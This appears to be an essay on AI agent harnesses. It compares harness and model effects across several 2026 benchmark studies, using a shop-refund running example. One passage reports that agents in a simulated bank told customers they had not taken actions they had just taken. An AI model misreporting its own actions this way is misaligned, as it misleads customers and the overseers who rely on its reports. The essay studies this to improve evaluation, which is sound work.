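Much of a harness makes up for weaknesses in the model. Worked examples show the model how to write a command, and planning tools help it keep track of a long job. A better model needs less of this help. Claude Opus 5, for example, solves 97% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with only a command line. Developers also train newer models to plan, use tools and recover from errors. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) expect models to gradually take over some of the work that harnesses do now.

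Help designed for old models can also get in the way of new ones, as when the tools in GitHub's code reviewer kept fetching extra code. If the only use of harnesses were to help weak models, each new model would make work on harnesses less valuable.

### What a better model can't supply

Harnesses and environments also provide things that no model has. Guo and colleagues point out that a model doesn't determine what it can observe, which actions it may take, where the system keeps its records, or how anyone checks the result. The refund system has parts of both kinds.

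| Part of the refund system | Could a better model replace it? |
|---|---|
| A worked example of a refund | Probably, because the model would know how to call the tools |
| A fixed order of steps | Often, if the model plans well |
| The record of an earlier refund | No, because the model can't know about a payment that nobody recorded |
| The payment service's reply | No, because reasoning can't reveal whether a card has expired |
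| A one-hour hold on payments | No, because after the money has left, the shop may be unable to get it back |
| A limit on the refund total | Only if the model never makes this mistake and no customer can talk it into one |

A stronger model can make more use of its environment. It might copy a file before editing it, or check a payment's status without being told to. But it still needs somewhere to put the copy and a tool that reports the status.

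Better models may also do more total damage if companies trust them with more work. Suppose a shop's agent handles 10,000 refunds a year and gets 1% wrong, making 100 errors. If a new model makes errors a tenth as often but handles ten times as many payments, it still makes 100 errors a year, and fewer staff may be watching. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable when it works alone than when a person reviews its output. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone.

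None of this shows that a harness has to be elaborate. Good payment records, a limit and a delay might be enough. Experiments are needed to find out how much the rest of the harness matters for strong models.

### What leaderboards show

Guo and colleagues collected published scores for the same model in different harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between the best and worst harness was wide for GPT-4o and narrow for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the gap was wide even for much newer models. Their collection leaves out scores that developers reported with their own private harnesses.

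| Benchmark | Model | Worst harness | Best harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.6% | 4.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5 | 33.9% | 49.6% | 15.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 76.4% | 18.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% | 80.2% | 20.8 |

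These scores don't come from a controlled comparison. In the row for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the lowest score belongs to Opus 4 and the highest to Opus 4.5, and another score comes from a run with extended reasoning. With Opus 4 alone, the gap between two of the harnesses was 5.6 points. Teams also choose which models to pair with their harnesses, and they may tune a harness to the benchmark or allow more retries. The gap between the best and worst scores also tends to grow as more teams submit, even if their harnesses are no more varied.

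*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the same harnesses across several models, using results from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. A version of SWE-agent with extra tools outscored the minimal mini-SWE-agent by 10.4 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.5 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.

Part of this decline occurs because better models leave fewer bugs to fix. The gain from the extra tools was 22%, 21% and 17% of the bugs that mini-SWE-agent failed to fix, a much smaller decline. For another harness, OpenHands, the share fell from 29% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 16% with Claude Sonnet 4. So stronger models seem to need less help with this kind of task, but the change is smaller than the raw scores suggest.

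### Bug fixes and larger jobs

Hu and colleagues then ran their own experiment with five Qwen and five DeepSeek models. Each model attempted three kinds of software task with both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, a full commercial-style harness.

On 300 bug reports and feature requests from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 percentage points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 points, or eight tasks, with the strongest. But OpenCode helped the weakest DeepSeek model very little and the middle ones more. With the strongest DeepSeek model, it solved 34.3% of the tasks, compared with 33.7% for mini-SWE-agent, a difference of two tasks.

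Larger and more open-ended jobs gave the opposite result. The ProgramBench benchmark asks an agent to rebuild a whole program after studying how a finished copy behaves. On 70 programs, only the newest model in each family consistently did better with OpenCode. The researchers saw a similar pattern on 54 tasks that required agents to find their own way of using existing software projects. They suggest that fixing a bug follows a familiar routine, which models may have practised in training, while only a strong model can make use of a complex harness on an unfamiliar job.

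That explanation is plausible, but 54 and 70 tasks are small samples. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning modes and limited ProgramBench runs to 300 steps instead of the usual 1,000. Agents with reasoning turned on or more steps might depend less on the harness.

To find out which features help, Hu and colleagues added them to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and ran the two strongest models on all 200 ProgramBench programs.

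| Change from plain mini-SWE-agent, in points | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tools for reading, writing and finding files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Helper agents designed for this kind of job | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Shortening the history to save space | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All the added features together | +7.4 | +6.2 |
| OpenCode instead | +8.8 | +7.3 |

Shortening the history more than halved the text the models read, but it probably also removed requirements they needed later. Helper agents with general roles, such as "architecture design", also lowered scores. A harness can therefore lower even a strong model's performance if it hides information or divides the work badly.

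The specialised helpers seem to have corrected how much the agents experimented with the original program. When rebuilding jq, a data-processing tool, the plain agent tried the original 133 times and its version passed 25% of the tests. The agent with all the features tried it 43 times and passed 68%. When rebuilding a calendar program, the plain agent tried the original only three times and passed 62%, while the agent with all the features tried it 45 times and passed 75%. Hu and colleagues chose these two cases as illustrations, but the cases show that strong models can still misjudge how much to investigate.

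### Instructions that help one model and hurt another

Extra instructions are the easiest part of a harness to add, but their effects can be hard to predict. In *It's Not the Capability*, Cho (2026) gave six models 24 small tasks with three versions of the prompt. The light version had two lines. The balanced version added a four-step process and a list of files the model could change. The strict version had six stages, success criteria and instructions for checking the work. Each model attempted each task once per version, for 432 runs in all.

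| Tasks solved out of 24 | Light | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 | 14 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, with reasoning | 21 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23 | 23 | 21 |
| Gemma4, 2B | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 0 | 14 | 1 |
| LLaMA 3.2, 3B | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse with either of the longer prompts, and all 18 of its failures with them were formatting errors. Cho suggests that the detailed process led the model to explain its work when the task required only data in a fixed format. A harness might have recovered some of these answers by extracting the data from the surrounding text.

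The evidence that strict instructions helped Qwen3.5-122B is much weaker. It solved one more task with the strict prompt than with the light one, which could easily be luck, although it also answered about a third faster. With 24 tasks and one attempt at each, a score of 14 has a 95% confidence interval from about 9 to 19. Neither Gemini 2.5 Flash nor Qwen3.5-122B is close to the frontier now, though Cho calls them frontier models. The most useful finding is that the same prompt change made one model fail about a third more of the tasks and had no effect on another, and the models' sizes did not predict which would happen.

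### Is the model or the harness to blame?

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four models in four harnesses on up to six benchmarks, with four attempts at every task. It analysed 52,168 trajectories, including those from some additional tests. The table shows average success on 45 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench and on LOCA-Bench's 75 planning tasks, which require the agent to keep track of a lot of text.

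| Model | Bug fixing, OpenCode | Bug fixing, Codex CLI | Planning, OpenCode | Planning, Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 62.8% | 30.6% | 21.0% | 87.0% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 48.9% | 10.6% | 27.7% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 32.2% | 36.1% | 31.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 22.2% | 26.7% | 21.0% | 36.3% |

On bug fixing, MiniMax M3 scored almost twice as high as DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview in OpenCode but lower in Codex CLI. A test in only one harness could therefore mislead a team about which model fixes bugs better. Codex CLI was the worst of the four harnesses for MiniMax on bug fixing and by far the best on planning, so MiniMax's low bug-fixing score there doesn't show that either the model or the harness is bad in general.

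A simple example shows how to separate a bad component from a bad match. Suppose the shop's old model succeeds on 80% of refunds in a plain harness and 90% in a detailed one, while a new model succeeds on 92% and 86%. The old model averages 85%, the plain harness averages 86%, and all four combinations average 87%. If the effects of model and harness simply added up, the old model in the plain harness would succeed on

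85 + 86 − 87 = 84%

of refunds. Its actual rate is 80%, so this combination does 4 points worse than its parts suggest. The detailed harness helps the old model and hurts the new one, and blaming either component for all the failures would be a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues apply this calculation to how often runs finish cleanly, meaning they end normally and leave a result the scoring program can read. For Kimi K2.7 in Pi CLI, another of the harnesses, the rate was 8.7 points higher than predicted. On individual benchmarks, some combinations of model and harness were more than 15 points above or below the prediction.

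A run can also finish cleanly but fail at the task. On ClawMark, a set of office tasks that span several days, Kimi finished cleanly every time in Codex CLI but scored only 12 out of 100. In DeepAgents it finished cleanly just over half the time and scored 59. Kimi also scored 12 in Pi CLI. In 40.5% of the Pi CLI runs, Kimi wrote in its reasoning that it would act, but its reply contained no action. This never happened in DeepAgents. But the Pi CLI runs without this problem scored almost as badly, so it doesn't explain the low scores.

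Recording how a run ends can still help narrow down the cause of a failure. If the refund agent often crashes or times out, the developer should look first at the tool interface and error handling. If it stops normally without submitting the refund, the rule for ending a run may be wrong. If it submits a refund for the wrong item, the developer should read the trajectory to see what information the model had.

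A harness that works well with several models can still be a sensible default. On average, OpenCode reached 87% of the best score that any of the four harnesses achieved with the same model on the same benchmark (95% interval, 84% to 90%), while the next best, Pi CLI, reached 77%. Choosing a harness from two models' results and using it with a third always meant choosing OpenCode, which was the best harness for two of the three models and 2.7 points below the best for the other. This is encouraging but covers only three models. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, ran only in Codex CLI, so the results can't show whether the best models depend less on their harnesses.

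### The same model under a bank's rules

Harnesses can change how often agents break rules as well as how often they complete tasks. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four open models in a simulated bank with a long policy manual. Each model handled 156 cases in each of five harnesses, for a total of 3,120 conversations. A case counted as correct if the agent did everything required and nothing forbidden. Ordinary code, not a language model, scored the actions and messages.

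| Harness | qwen3.8-flash-next | deepseek-v4-flash | gemma-4-31b | deepseek-v4.1-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 91.7% | 88.5% | 93.6% | 88.5% |
| Agent with the full manual | 89.7% | 84.6% | 92.3% | 88.5% |
| Agent that must search the manual | 82.1% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 87.8% |
| Agent with a long customer history | 88.5% | 85.9% | 91.7% | 87.8% |
| Agent with a reviewer | 93.6% | 92.9% | 92.3% | 89.7% |

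The Qwen model ranked first with a reviewer and last when it had to search the manual, a difference of 11.5 points. For deepseek-v4.1-flash, scores differed by only 1.9 points across harnesses. However, the test of whether the harness affected some models more than others gave p = 0.07, which is suggestive but misses the usual 0.05 threshold. The 156 cases are also variations on 39 situations, so they provide less evidence than 156 independent cases would.

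Averaged over the models, the results varied little, from 87.3% to 92.1%. Earlier studies had also found small average effects. Huyut cites one by Gringras in which the harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety test scores, although it had a large effect on some individual models.

The reviewer, a second copy of the same model, could block an action before it happened. It reduced the share of cases with violations from 9.6% to 6.4% without making the agent refuse more legitimate requests. It didn't help with the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan, probably because it miscounted the days the same way the agent did. The agent got about 30% of those cases wrong with every harness. The models ran with reasoning turned off, and a stronger model might count correctly, but a few lines of code can calculate a date for any model.

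In 26% of the cases with violations, the agent told the customer it had not taken an action that it had just taken. For example, it might cancel a loan after the deadline and then write that cancellation was no longer possible. This happened most often in the fixed workflow, which made the model list its actions before writing its message. In some replies, the model corrected its date calculation partway through the message, after the forbidden action was already on the list. The harness caused part of the problem by requiring a decision before the model had finished its reasoning. These figures depend on two language models that compared messages with actions, but Huyut checked 100 conversations without seeing the models' labels and mostly agreed with them on these denials.

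### Have better models become more reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that reliability improved far less than accuracy. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, which asks agents to answer questions by searching the web and working with files. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then repeated the tests with reworded requests, changed data formats, and tools that failed 20% of the time, and calculated twelve measures of reliability.

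| Dimension | The measures | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same | Still low, and smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better |
| Robustness | How much success remains after tool failures, format changes and rewording | Most models coped with failures and new formats, but rewording affected some much more than others |
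| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than failures, and a score that combines the two | Confidence matched average success better, but on GAIA it became no better at identifying failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violation is | The newest models broke fewer rules |

Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's structured tools make consistent behaviour easier, while the open web gives an agent more ways to go wrong. This fits the idea that an orderly environment makes agents more reliable, but the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in the harness used. Because each benchmark was run with only one harness, the study can't show how much of the unreliability comes from the models.

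The way the researchers measure consistency also makes progress look smaller. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its outcome consistency for that task is

(2p − 1)²

Consistency equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose an old model always failed at a task and a new one succeeds 60% of the time. Consistency falls from 1 to 0.04, while the chance of five successes in a row (pass^5) rises from 0 to 8%. The new model is better but harder to plan around, because a shop using it can no longer simply send all such tasks to staff.

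The robustness results give some support for waiting. Most recent models coped well when database fields were renamed or a tool failed temporarily, so a shop may not need to protect them from every small change. However, a capable model can still be unreliable, and Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately. They accept that a model that never fails would be perfectly reliable, but point out that current models are far from that.

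Results for newer models are still sparse. In tests by Dokme and colleagues, one newer model, GPT-6.1-sol, seldom recovered completely from mistakes it inherited. Those tests don't measure its everyday reliability, but they give little reason to think that newer models have made recovery tools unnecessary.

### Testing the model and harness together

A benchmark score describes a model in a particular harness, so a company can't assume that a high-scoring model will do as well in its own system. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) likewise recommend that a company retest the affected parts of a deployed system after changing its model, prompt, tools or workflow, because its earlier evidence may no longer hold.

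When the shop considers a new model, it can test both the old and new models in its current harness and in a simpler one. This would show whether instructions written for the old model make the new one perform worse. The tests should run on a copy of the shop's data and score what happened to the orders and payments, since an agent can deny its own actions in its messages.

A small test can't reliably detect a small difference between versions. The shop would need about 1,350 refunds for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 90% to 93% at the usual 5% significance level. It could use fewer if both versions handled the same refunds. A few dozen would reveal only a large problem, such as the Gemini model's formatting errors.

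Tests like these can show that the new model no longer needs a worked example or a planning step. They are much less useful for deciding whether to remove a payment limit. A test of 1,000 refunds would probably miss a mistake that the new model makes once in 10,000 refunds. The shop would then see the same success rate with and without the limit, even though the limit could prevent a large overpayment a few months later.
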